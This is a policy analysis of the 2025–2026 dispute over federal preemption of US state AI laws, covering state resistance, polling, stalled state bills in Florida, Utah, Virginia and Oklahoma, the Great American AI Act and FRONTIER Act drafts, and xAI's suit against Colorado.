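State officials of both parties began writing to Congress well before the order. Forty attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, opposed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. A month later, 17 of the 27 Republican governors, including those of Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Utah, also wrote to Congress to oppose it (Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2025). The RGA, the Republican governors' political organisation, presented the letter as praising Trump's budget bill while asking Congress to drop one part of it.

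When supporters of preemption turned to the defence bill that November, 36 attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories objected, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* counts 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and 3 independents among them. The attorneys general of Idaho and Utah signed, but those of Iowa and Nebraska did not. Guffey and Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator in South Dakota, organised a separate letter from 280 legislators. In June 2026 more than 200 legislators from 42 states opposed a draft federal bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*.

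The legislators' letters show less support than they may appear to, because 280 signers are under 4% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. The governors and attorneys general are a much larger share of their colleagues, though attorneys general enforce these laws and have their own powers to defend. Signing a letter also doesn't commit anyone to permanent state regulation. The recurring complaint is that Congress would remove state laws without adequately replacing them, and the Republicans who wrote to Trump in March offered to work with federal officials on consistent rules.

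### What polls found about who should regulate AI

Public support for state rules depends heavily on the alternative pollsters offer. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption, asked about blocking state laws. Fox News offered a list of possible regulators (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). The University of Pennsylvania asked which level of government should lead (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only AIPI, a group that favours AI regulation, let people choose state rules as a stopgap (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

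| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 voters | Support or oppose blocking states from regulating AI | Oppose 57%, support 19% |
| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Who should regulate AI | Technology industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating" AI | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
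| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Which view "comes closer" to yours | States may regulate until Congress passes a law 50%, states may set their own rules 20%, states may not regulate 16%, not sure 14% |

In the AIPI poll, 70% would let states regulate AI now, but most of those people would have the states give way once Congress acts. That position is consistent with both opposing a block on state laws and preferring federal leadership. An earlier poll, from May 2025, let people choose both levels of government, and 73% did, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Republicans in that poll opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31%.

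Support for state leadership on AI differs little by party. In the Annenberg survey, 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans wanted state governments to lead. Democrats were more likely to choose the federal government, by 57% to 47%, even though the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found them more doubtful than Republicans that it can regulate AI effectively. Those doubts may reflect distrust of the current administration. Few voters in either party support state laws out of a belief in federalism. They support them mainly because Congress has not passed a law of its own, and a federal law they thought adequate would probably remove much of that support.

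## The case for states waiting for Congress

Although most of the likely voters in the AIPI poll would let states regulate AI for now, some state leaders would rather wait for Congress. They include Republicans who agree with President Trump that AI is a federal matter and Democrats who feared losing federal money.

### Reasons for holding back

Florida's Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, wants the federal government to regulate AI. He said he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech", according to ClickOrlando's *'Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights' frozen in Florida House* (2026). In April he added that nothing in the December 2025 order gave states a mandate to "have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence", according to Caputo's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). States don't need a mandate to legislate, but his doubt about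 the state's ability is more serious, because Florida's legislature normally meets for only about two months a year.

Other leaders see little benefit in acting early or alone. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the technology committee in Virginia's House, said that "being a leader doesn't mean you have to be first", and that Virginia could learn from other states' laws (WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026)). The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that Dan McCay, a Republican state senator in Utah, said a bill on large developers "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". But the bill defined those developers by computing power and revenue, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its offices. A better argument for waiting was that California and New York already had similar laws, so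 a third would have added little.

Legislators in both parties worried about losing federal money. Louisiana had roughly $800 million in BEAD money at risk, according to The Center Square, a news service. "We stand to lose a lot of money," said Jay Luneau, a Democratic state senator there. A legislator may reasonably prefer a known sum for rural internet to the uncertain benefits of a chatbot law.

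Perez also worried that a Florida law would clash with the federal standards Trump had proposed, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AI legislation update*. If Congress overrode such a law within months, the state and the companies would have wasted their effort. This worry was fair in the spring but is less convincing now. By late November Congress had still passed no statute overriding state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the leading House bill, wanted more protective state laws to stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

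### Oklahoma

Republican-led Oklahoma passed little AI legislation in 2026. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) linked this to the order in its headline, but the bills provide little evidence for that explanation.

| Bill | Subject | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HB 3299 | Harmful deepfakes; AI in political advertisements | Passed a House committee, got no floor vote |
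| HB 3544 | Chatbots and minors | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| HB 3546 | Denying AI systems legal personhood | Passed the House 94–2, died in the Senate |
| A third bill by the sponsor of HB 3544 and HB 3546 | State agencies' use of AI | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| SB 1521 | Chatbot safety | Passed the Senate; the House passed an amended version 90–0 on 28 April |
| HB 3244 | AI in aggravated identity theft | Went to the governor on 30 April |
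| SB 1734 | AI in schools | Became law on 12 May |

The House votes come from PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) and BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1521* (2026). The entry on identity theft comes from AI Law Wiki's *News-Oklahoma-AI-Bills-April-2026* (2026). SB 1521 apparently never reached Governor Kevin Stitt. Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma continues to lack substantial guardrails for using generative AI* listed limits on minors' use of chatbots among the failed proposals.

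None of the sponsors who explained why their bills failed blamed Trump. Neil Hays, who wrote the deepfake bill, heard only that it lacked the votes. Cody Maynard, who wrote the three bills that died in the Senate, told HPPR that "a lot of bills got caught up in the Senate this year". He did not think any of his bills conflicted with the order, which he understood to exempt measures for children.

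Similar bills had also failed before the order. In 2024 an Oklahoma "AI Bill of Rights" passed the House and died in a Senate committee, and a broader bill stalled in 2025, according to OK Energy Today's *Trump AI Order Could Impact Oklahoma AI Laws* (2025). The order did not visibly deter Stitt, a Republican, who threatened in June to call a special session to outlaw deceptive AI-made campaign content. Some senators may have had the order in mind without saying so, but the Senate's habits explain these failures at least as well.

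### Florida

Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" would have barred companion chatbots from talking with minors without a parent's consent and required them to remind users that they were not talking to a human. Companies would have had 45 days to fix violations before facing fines of $50,000. A company that recklessly gave a minor access without consent could have owed the child up to $10,000. The House version would also have stopped AI companies from selling personal information and required consent for commercial use of a person's AI-generated likeness.

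House leaders sent their version to four committees, which has historically signaled that leadership opposes a bill, according to Around Osceola's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation*. The Senate passed its version on 4 March with only two votes against. Perez still refused to take it up and said the House and the White House were "on the same page", Caputo (2026) reported in *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*.

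DeSantis had answered the federal argument in December by saying that "an executive order can't block the states" (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order*). He put the bill on the agenda of a special session that opened on 28 April. The Senate passed it again that day, almost unanimously, but no House member had filed a version, and Perez declined to act. DeSantis called this "typical political shenanigans" (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). A party operative told Mitchell that DeSantis could call another session after November, when Perez would no longer be speaker.

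The White House contacted Perez and his staff about the bill in February, but a source close to the House leadership told Mitchell that Perez already opposed it. He was also in a wider feud with the governor and the Senate, which was bitter enough to stall the budget. Leading the Future, the industry's political network, endorsed Perez in April, weeks after his first refusal, so the endorsement itself cannot have caused it. Cost was hardly the obstacle, since the state's legal department had asked for only $987,062 to hire six people, according to The Capitolist (2026). The order gave Perez a respectable Republican reason to refuse, but he might well have refused without it.

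### Utah

Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, applied to companies that train a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties fell on those that also earn at least $500 million a year. Under the text in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), these companies would have had to:

- publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
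- publish and follow a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users
- report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life was in danger

A first violation could have cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

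A House committee approved the bill unanimously in late January. It stalled at the start of February, before the White House sent its memo on the 12th, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). White House officials had already been calling Fiefia for about two weeks to urge him to drop the bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 15 February. They offered no changes that would satisfy them. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and gives no legal grounds.

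UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote. The House filed it among its failed bills on 6 March (BillTrack50, 2026), although some later accounts say it failed in the Senate. The programme would have cost the state about $105,000 a year, so money is again a poor explanation for its failure. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them.

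At first, Fiefia told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of "a future partnership and dialogue". Later he said it was especially important to defend states' rights when a fellow Republican held power. In June he beat McCay in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He is now senator-elect and plans to keep working on AI.

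Utah Governor Spencer Cox said in February that regulation "should be left to the states", referring mainly to chatbots and children. By September he wanted Congress to set a national framework for AI development that included whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Fiefia's bill would have introduced both measures in Utah.

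### Virginia

Democrats control Virginia's legislature and governorship, so loyalty to Trump does not explain their caution. In February Hayes required that AI bills not conflict with the state's data protection act, have a significant cost that the budget did not cover, or put BEAD money at risk. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) reports that his committee put off three bills until 2027, two on chatbots and one on health insurers' use of AI. Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat who sponsored one of the chatbot bills, had thought it was safe because it dealt with children, until she saw the White House oppose Utah's bill, which also covered child safety.

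Two news reports make Hayes's explanation more credible. WMRA's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he struck one of his own bills, on bots that buy up concert tickets, after a group that included the governor's office flagged it as a risk. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) quotes a statement from Governor Abigail Spanberger's office that it worked with sponsors to account for federal actions that put the money at risk.

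The sum at stake was less clear. Hayes put it at $300 million, then at over $800 million, and in May at $1.48 billion. The last figure is about the size of Virginia's whole allocation, not just the leftover part.

He also told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology". Saddam Salim, the Democrat behind the insurance bill, said in February that the funding concerns were "real", but in the spring he called the order a "smoke screen" for excessive caution. Bill Stanley, a Republican senator, wasn't worried about the funding at all.

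Virginia passed some AI measures, including an advisory board on AI safety and a bill on guidance for schools. The schools bill fell well short of the mandate its sponsor, Sam Rasoul, had wanted, and he said one aim was "not to encroach on the EO". Hayes has promised rules on chatbots and young people for 2027.

### How far the order deterred states

Besides issuing the order, the White House lobbied legislators directly in at least six Republican-led states, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by PYMNTS, a business news site. The six were Florida, Louisiana, Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah.

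The clearest evidence of deterrence comes from Louisiana, where sponsors withdrew bipartisan bills after hearing that officials opposed them and threatened the state's BEAD broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). In Missouri, a bill on liability for harm caused by AI stalled over fears of losing nearly $900 million in broadband funds, according to Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). In Tennessee, the Republican senator Ken Yager admitted that he had amended his transparency bill "at the suggestion of the White House" (Axios' *Scoop*, 9 April 2026). According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, the intervention "gutted" the bill, but the administration let states go ahead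 with rules on companion chatbots.

The same threat to broadband money did not stop Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska from passing chatbot laws, though Virginia shelved bills on the same subject. Nebraska passed its law in the same session in which the White House raised concerns about a separate bill on AI risk and transparency. Direct lobbying seems to have worked best against bills on frontier developers in Republican-led states. Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee considered such bills, but none had a frontier law by October. Illinois, where the White House has far less influence over the governing party, passed one.

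Most bills fail in any year, so a bill's failure after a White House call is weak evidence that the call caused it. The evidence is stronger if the bill was advancing before the call, if the person who stopped it gives the call or the money as the reason, and if that person had wanted the bill to pass. Louisiana's withdrawals and Hayes's decision to strike his own bill meet the last two conditions. Utah's bill meets the first, and Oklahoma's bills meet none.

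The rise in bills introduced in 2026 does not show whether the order deterred states. Filing a bill is easy, and the pressure fell mostly on later stages, when leaders decide what gets a vote and sponsors decide what to cut. Brennen's count of new laws was somewhat lower by July than a year earlier, which is consistent with either mild deterrence or an ordinary bad year. A better test would compare similar bills before and after the order, in states with much leftover BEAD money and states with little. If the threat worked, bills should have fared worse in states with more money to lose. Even that test would miss bills that sponsors weakened before filing or never filed.

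Virginia may provide a simpler test in 2027, when its postponed bills can return. If the legislature passes them once the broadband money is safe, the threat was probably a large part of the reason for the delay. Salim's "smoke screen" explanation will look better if the bills stall even then.

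## The case for a federal law that replaces some state laws

In June 2026, the state leaders waiting for Congress got a first detailed look at what a bipartisan federal law might contain. Its sponsors hold a fourth position on who should regulate AI. They accept that Congress may stop states from regulating some things, as long as it puts real duties on AI developers in exchange. In March, the White House had asked for limits on states with few duties for developers. Supporters of the fourth position have to decide how much state law to give up in exchange for federal duties, and the drafts of 2026 differed widely on this.

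### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, backed the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, until then an ally of the groups fighting preemption. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, Trahan wrote that she was moved by the April announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Her old allies were alarmed before the bill's text was public. On 21 May, a coalition that included the Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws".

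Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June with two more members from each party. The 269-page discussion draft was meant to draw comments before anyone formally introduced it. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that policy for a technology like this "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

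The main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets them out. These companies would have to:

- publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger
- hire a federally licensed outside organisation to check that they follow the plan and that the plan is good enough

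Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the outside organisations, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. Much of the rest of the draft dealt with jobs, education, research and cybersecurity. Employers, for example, would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

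In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Development here means what a developer does to a model before releasing it, such as choosing its training goals, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their generally applicable laws, common law (including product liability claims), and laws on how people use or deploy AI.

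### Which state laws would fall

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names five state laws that the draft bill would displace in whole or in part. It says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers. The draft would also preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. The distinction between federalizing and preempting is political, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill itself does not make it. The three frontier laws would stop applying, and a federal version would replace them. Even reporters found this confusing, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan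 AI regulation bill* wrongly told readers that the draft would not override those laws.

Critics expected the draft to override many more state laws. According to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that protections for artists, civil rights and children online were at risk. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who calls himself "an AI safety guy", made the most careful version of this argument. His objection is harder to dismiss because he wants a federal law and thought the draft contained the best framework anyone had proposed.

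Bullock's argument depends on the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. A court could read it narrowly and strike down a state law only if the law's text names AI development as its subject. He thinks a court would more likely look at what the law makes companies do. He points to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which a federal statute barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had instead banned the sale of certain pork. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, and because any state could otherwise have avoided the federal statute by rewording its rules as sales bans.

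On that reading, a state law on deployment falls if companies can realistically obey it only by changing how they develop their models. Bullock's list of laws that would almost certainly go includes:

- Texas's AI act, which among other things forbids developing a system in order to produce child sexual abuse material
- the act with which Colorado replaced its 2024 law
- some California privacy rules on automated decision-making technology

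He was unsure about chatbot laws like Idaho's. They apply to the company that operates the chatbot, but if it can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, described the draft as largely preserving state authority over deployment. It too asked, in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, where development ends and deployment begins.

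Bullock was predicting how courts would read an untested phrase, and he admitted that other commentators expected the bill to override only the three frontier laws. But the sponsors could have removed the doubt with a clearer sentence. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors largely did so. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turned one part of the June draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The bill left out the draft's chapters on jobs and research and replaced the preemption clause.

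Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how a developer handles those risks, and reports of safety incidents. Section 9(c), the savings clause, lists what the act leaves to the states. Its most important addition is an explicit exemption for laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems, including rules on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls.

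| | Great American AI Act, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What states may not do | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Put new substantive obligations on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
| What states keep | Generally applicable laws; common-law claims; laws on use and deployment | Generally applicable laws; laws on use and deployment that put no duties on model development; laws protecting minors; rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI |
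| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Replaced | Replaced, according to the sponsors |
| California law on training-data summaries | Falls | Probably stands |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Falls, according to Bullock | Probably stands |
| Chatbot laws for minors | Uncertain | Stand |

The training-data law probably survives because section 9 covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. Colorado's act survives for a similar reason, since notice to a loan applicant falls outside the three areas. This is close to what Bullock had called "a very reasonable compromise", in which Congress replaces state laws on catastrophic risk with federal ones.

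One remaining problem with the clause is the word "new". If it means obligations that a state had not yet imposed when the bill became law, the three existing frontier laws could survive. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, a state might keep any rule that matches the federal text. The sponsors clearly intended neither meaning, because the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. But a court would start from the text, and companies and states would probably spend years arguing about the word.

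Preemption would also apply more widely than the federal duties. The duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, while section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A company below the threshold would have no duties under the federal act, and no state could make it publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could widen this gap by raising the threshold through regulation, but it could not lower the threshold. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring them under the rules.

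The bill also overrides state law outside section 9. The licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would be immune from state lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. An injured person could sue one only in federal court, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection removes one of the main reasons an assessor has to be careful, though the sponsors probably thought that few firms would take on the work without it.

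The federal duties grew stricter in places. The bill sorts frontier developers by size. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must publish a plan and have an outside party audit their compliance every year. "Very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also keep a licensed assessor, who reports to the government at least every six months. Scott Franklin of Florida, a Republican sponsor, said in a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office that this limits the rules to "the handful of companies" at the frontier and spares start-ups.

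The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire within 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

Section 8 of the July bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock described the government as scrambling, with powers that Congress had never designed for AI. The bill would therefore have limited improvised regulation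 by the federal government as well as by the states.

### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of the exchange argue that the federal government can implement the same duties in ways that no state can, which is a stronger argument than the familiar one about fifty different sets of rules. Bullock's example is auditing. Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, but the developer picks and pays the auditor, and the act gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Auditors would then compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licences of lenient auditors. Bullock also notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, satisfies California's law with a plan that gives only a cursory description of its safeguards. Federal regulations could set a minimum quality for such plans.

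This depends on who runs the agency. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Trahan's staff responded that state attorneys general could receive the developers' reports and sue under the federal law, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". That answer is only partly convincing, because state attorneys general could not make up for a commerce secretary who wrote weak rules.

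Opponents say that the bills would stop states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" for this reason, and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A comparable minimum wage law would raise the federal minimum to California's level and forbid any state to go higher. Workers in most states would gain at first, but after that only Congress could raise the minimum.

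The laws states would have passed later therefore matter more than the handful they would lose at once. Bullock expects the risks to become harder to deny as models improve, and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. He feared that the June draft would lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework", because state laws have been so much easier to pass than federal ones. Trahan's staff replied that preemption would lapse after three years, forcing Congress to return to the subject. Three years is a long time in AI, but the time limit was a real concession. The sponsors dropped it in the July bill, which narrowed the preemption but made it permanent.

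Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On Bullock's reading, the June draft failed that test because it would have removed state laws on child safety and consumer notice without setting federal rules on either. The July bill comes close to meeting the test, except for the gap below the computing threshold.

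Some supporters of preemption would see even that as too little. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) discussed another frontier framework, from Democratic senator Maria Cantwell. He argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork of state rules had proved costly for other digital technologies. He saw preemption as the main benefit of a federal law, while Trahan had accepted it as a concession.

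### Other offers

Republican senators had their own proposals. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released the first full legislative text for a federal AI framework, according to MultiState, well before the June draft. It covered consumer safety, child protection, platform liability and intellectual property. It also has titles on protecting electricity customers from the costs of data centres and on copies of people's voices and likenesses (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). These are largely the subjects that the Great American AI Act left out. Chuck Grassley of Iowa had a narrower bill to protect AI company employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Bullock considered it the best model for federal whistleblower rules and thought the June draft much weaker.

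Anthropic wrote a bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates quickly called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could block the model first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Anthropic also backs Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, so the leak gave critics good reason to read proposals closely even when they come from supporters of regulation.

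In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves.

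### Why nothing passed

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a vote indefinitely. Republicans held 53 seats, so a preemption bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party even if every Republican supported it. This gave Obernolte a practical reason to look for a Democratic partner, and it let Democrats negotiate what they would get in return for their support.

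The June draft did not win over Trahan's own party. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). One of them, Ted Lieu of California, had earlier led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. The state legislators who wrote to Congress against the draft in June were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The White House objected for the opposite reason, having been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. Bullock described the draft as a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", and saw no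 sign that either party's leaders backed the sponsors.

Congress also had little time. On 9 June Trahan said that "something needs to happen this year" but that she could not predict how long it would take, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was introduced little more than three months before the midterm elections. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. Democrats also had a reason to wait. Axios had predicted in June that if they won the House, their own framework, rather than Trahan's bipartisan deal, would probably become the basis for federal legislation.

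The narrower preemption clause in July addressed much of the June criticism, but the bill still did not advance. Its failure is weak evidence about whether the scope of preemption was the main obstacle, because the bill had so little time.

### After the midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Trahan soon changed her offer to a federal floor, which would leave more protective state laws in place, in an outline dated 19 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that month. The outline drops the main concession Obernolte had obtained from her, but it has no clause to compare with section 9(b), and courts would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

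In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) wrote that the requirements in the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republican control but were now "table stakes". Her updated FRONTIER Act would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model. Parts of the act are close to what Amodei had proposed.

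Trahan also argued that state laws have not made the country lose its lead over China, pointing out that California's frontier law has applied since January and many of the top AI companies are still there. This is a fair point, but large companies rarely move within a year over a duty to publish safety plans, so their staying is weak evidence of what stricter laws would do.

Even with a majority, Democrats would still need Republican votes in the Senate under the current rules if they held fewer than 60 seats. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A strict federal law that left state laws standing would be nearly the opposite of what the White House requested in March, so he would probably veto it.

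But Trump's position is less fixed than it was in March. After the Mythos announcement he ordered voluntary government testing of the most capable models, and senior officials considered compulsory licensing. He might accept real duties on developers if the bill also limited the states. That would bring Congress back to something like the July bargain, though Democrats could ask for more. Democrats are also under less pressure to settle than the industry, because the state laws remain in force while Congress passes nothing. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

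By early December Congress had passed no preemption. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire, including the FRONTIER Act. Republicans who want preemption have a strong reason to try before that date. They would probably have to attach it to a bill that Congress cannot easily reject, such as the annual defence bill, where the same attempt failed in 2025. Senate Democrats could block it again, and they have little reason to make concessions now, with a majority only weeks away.

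## Whether the federal government can override state AI laws without Congress

Without a statute from Congress, the administration can act against state AI laws only through lawsuits, federal agency rules and statements, and conditions on federal money. By early December 2026, no court had struck down a state AI law at the administration's request. The threat to withhold money had stopped some state bills, but the government had apparently not withheld money from any state.

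Even when a state AI law conflicts with federal law, a company must keep obeying the state law until a court agrees that federal law overrides it, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in its analysis of the December 2025 order.

### How a state law ends up in federal court

A company can break a state AI law, wait for the state to penalise it, and argue preemption in its defence. That is risky, so it may prefer to sue first. States are mostly immune from private lawsuits in federal court, but a company that faces a credible threat of enforcement can sue the official who enforces the law. One state can also sue another. The Justice Department can appear in support of the challenger in all these cases.

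The Justice Department can also sue a state directly. It has sued Texas and Iowa over immigration laws, and Missouri over a law that declared federal gun rules invalid. In those cases it could point to federal law that the state law contradicted. Doing so is much harder with AI because there is no national standard, as Trump acknowledges in his order. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks judges may therefore look closely at whether a state AI law injures the federal government in a way that entitles it to sue.

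Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, made a more practical objection in June on the Washington Legal Foundation's blog. A lawsuit can deal with only one law at a time, and the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional. Jung also noted that the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline under the order. It set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January, and a private company gave the task force its first opportunity three months later.

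### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to stop him from enforcing the state's 2024 AI act against the company from 30 June. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) made six claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection.

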